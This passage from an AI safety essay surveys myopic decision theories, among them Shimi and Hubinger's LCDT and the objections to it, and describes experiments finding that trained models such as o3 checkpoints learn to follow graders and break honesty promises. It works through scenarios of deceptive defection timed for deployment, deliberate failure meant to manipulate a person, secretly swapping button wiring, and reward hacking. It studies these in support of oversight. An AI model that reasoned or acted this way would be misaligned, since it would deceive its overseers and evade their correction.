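Xu and Hubinger give a second example, in which Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma and a coin toss decides whether their moves are swapped before scoring.

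| Moves | Alice's payoff without swaps | Alice's average payoff with swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| Alice cooperates, Bob defects | −1 | 0.5 |
| Alice defects, Bob cooperates | 2 | 0.5 |
| Both defect | −1 | −1 |

Alice never does worse by defecting if there are no swaps, but with swaps she does better by cooperating whatever Bob chooses, because half the time she receives the treatment she meant for him. Similarly, a model that can't tell training from deployment might behave well in both, or wait for signs of deployment, because of what it could gain if it turned out to be deployed.

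An agent can also arrive at cooperation without being uncertain about time. In the original button task, it may reason that its predecessor thinks as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and it gets 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, and it gets 0. The agent's choice is evidence about its predecessor's choice, even though it cannot cause it. Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning agent sometimes learned to cooperate through a cruder version of this correlation.

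An agent might also defer to its past self in order to exist. In another of Xu and Hubinger's examples, one button gives the present agent +1, and a second gives it -1 but gives the previous agent +10. The previous agent may have predicted which button the present agent would press before deciding whether to let a successor exist. If the present agent might itself be part of that prediction, it has a reason to press the second button. Without that possibility, it would seem to have no reason to, since it already exists.

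A short-sighted goal can also be the wrong goal. For example, an agent could care, at each moment, only about not pressing the button. Any sequence of actions fits some short-sighted goal, so knowing that a model is short-sighted never proves it safe. Xu and Hubinger doubt that this matters much in practice, since they see no way for training to gradually reach a goal such as "do well in training".

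One proposal is to look for a deliberately "dumb" decision theory. An agent using it would defect against copies of itself, reject deals with its past and future selves, and never doubt where or when it was. Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, already does much of this. But an agent using causal decision theory could gain by turning itself into an agent that makes such deals. A commenter pointed out that being certain of its location isn't enough, because an agent could be certain that it was in a simulation.

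### An agent that ignores its effect on other agents

In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Shimi and Hubinger (2021) propose "lonely" causal decision theory (LCDT), a modified causal decision theory. Before each choice, an LCDT agent finds every path in its causal model from its action to another agent's decision or to one of its own future decisions, and deletes the last arrow on that path. It replaces the missing input with a fixed expectation about its own action, then picks the best action in the altered model.

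This is the path-specific operation, with all other agents' decisions as the protected variables. Holtman made the same comparison in the comments and described the cut as removing an instrumental control incentive over future actions. The agent still learns from an accurate model and makes the cuts only when choosing an action.

One of Shimi and Hubinger's tests is an imitation task. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent earns 1 point for matching a person's choice in each of three rounds and 10 points for matching it in a fourth. In the fourth round the person picks one of two options at random, unless the agent got all three earlier rounds wrong, in which case the person copies the agent. Honest imitation earns 3 + 5 = 8 points on average, and failing on purpose earns 10, so an ordinary planner fails on purpose. An LCDT agent assumes that its early answers can't affect the person's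 last choice, so it expects each deliberate mistake to lose 1 point and gain nothing.

Another test models deception directly. The agent passes through training steps and then deployment steps, but can't tell which it is in. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the task, defecting in deployment earns 4, and cooperating throughout earns 0. With one step of each kind, the best fixed policy defects with probability 5/8, because cooperating in training gives the agent a chance to earn 4 in deployment. An LCDT agent always defects, because it disregards the results of its training actions, which pass through an overseer, and defecting earns more than cooperating in deployment.

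Shimi and Hubinger designed LCDT so that an agent that would defect in deployment also defects in training, where developers can see the defection and correct it.

The restriction limits what an LCDT agent can do. It can't usefully ask a person to open a door, because it assumes that asking won't affect what the person does. If its reward is a person's approval, it is indifferent between all its answers, because it assumes that none of them can affect the person's judgement. LCDT therefore conflicts with approval-based rewards. Shimi and Hubinger propose using LCDT agents mainly as simulators, for example to predict what a person would answer if they could consult many copies of themselves.

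### Objections to LCDT

A commenter asked what an LCDT agent should expect if it burns someone's kite. The agent must assume that this doesn't affect the person's next decision, so it may predict that they will keep flying a kite that no longer exists. Hubinger accepted that the agent's model is incoherent when it chooses, but thought this was harmless for an agent that only simulates. The commenter replied that a detailed simulation of a person would contain an agent, and that an LCDT agent would misjudge the effect of adjusting it.

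An LCDT agent can also change the effect of a person's decision without changing the decision itself. Suppose a person is about to press one of two buttons. The agent assumes it can't affect which one they press, but it can swap the buttons' wires. Shimi answered that the agent would have no reason to hide this, so overseers could notice it in training. But the commenter pointed out that if developers correct every case they notice, they may be left with the cases they don't notice.

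An agent that ignores its effects on other agents also ignores harm to them. An LCDT agent would accept any amount of damage for a tiny gain elsewhere, as long as the damage affected its utility only through other agents' decisions. Hubinger again replied that it would do the same in training. LCDT would therefore help developers detect bad goals, but they would have to accept the damage done in training to do so, and they would still need a way to produce good goals.

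Shimi and Hubinger themselves point out another weakness, which is that the agent has to know which parts of its model are agents. If it represents a person as a mass of interacting cells, none of which is an agent, it makes no cuts and can manipulate the person freely. Designers of path-specific objectives face a similar danger when they class part of a delicate state as robust.

LCDT doesn't remove the problem of uncertain location either. An attacker could run 1,000 simulated copies of the agent and have a simple program reward them for a particular action. Because the program isn't an agent, LCDT doesn't cut the causal path from the action through the program to the reward. An agent that thinks it is probably one of the copies therefore has a reason to take that action.

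LCDT specifies how an agent should reason, but developers would still have to get a network to reason that way. If they did this by training, they would again face the risk that the network learns a goal different from its training objective.

### Evidence from trained models

Recent experiments test whether training for reward produces models that aim for a high score from the grader, the automated process that evaluates their outputs. Such a model is hard to distinguish from one that aims to do what its developers intend, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

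Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards one way of writing a loop in Python and users prefer another. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. With $f$ as one of the two styles, the measure is

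$$\text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader prefers it} \;-\; \text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader opposes it}$$

A positive difference means that the model follows the grader's preferences over the other authority's. The documents describe only preferences and never show a model acting on them. Contrasting the grader with another authority matters because a model told only what the grader likes might infer that users like it too. The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and on short Python tasks it identified that authority every time.

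They then tested checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more on average, but their choices between other authorities changed little. In another test, a model could complete its task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

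| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader rewarded. So when the late checkpoint kept its promises, it was again following the grader. It seems to have learned to do what it believes a grader rewards, which is more general than learning how to do its training tasks.

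Training on one kind of reward hack can have a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues measured versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. These versions shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The paper also cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that training on overt reward hacking increased misbehaviour on unrelated prompts. Training against misbehaviour may not generalise as well. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that their alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

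These results show that learned goals can extend beyond the tasks that produced them, but not that they extend beyond the training horizon, since a completely short-sighted model could also want a good grade. In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), members of the same team say that their results fit both a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to serve a later aim. They think the first describes current models better. To tell the two apart, they suggest changing a model's beliefs about whether graders have any power over its supposed long-term goal. They also note that they never broadly compared models' behavior on unrelated prompts before and after the document training, so the documents may have changed more than beliefs.

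Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes much of current AIs' misbehaviour to poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. If that is right, changing which behaviour is rewarded in training should remove much of it, which supports methods that act on the training signal. But the essay allows that even with perfect grading, some environments might still reward the appearance of success, and that models could carry the habit of pursuing that appearance into real use.

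None of these experiments varied the training horizon. The MONA experiments did, but they evaluated agents on the same kinds of task used in training, so they don't directly test whether a model trained with a short horizon keeps ignoring later gains in unfamiliar settings. A direct test would be to train matched models with short and long horizons, then give both a new kind of task in which a sacrifice at one step brings a larger gain several steps later.
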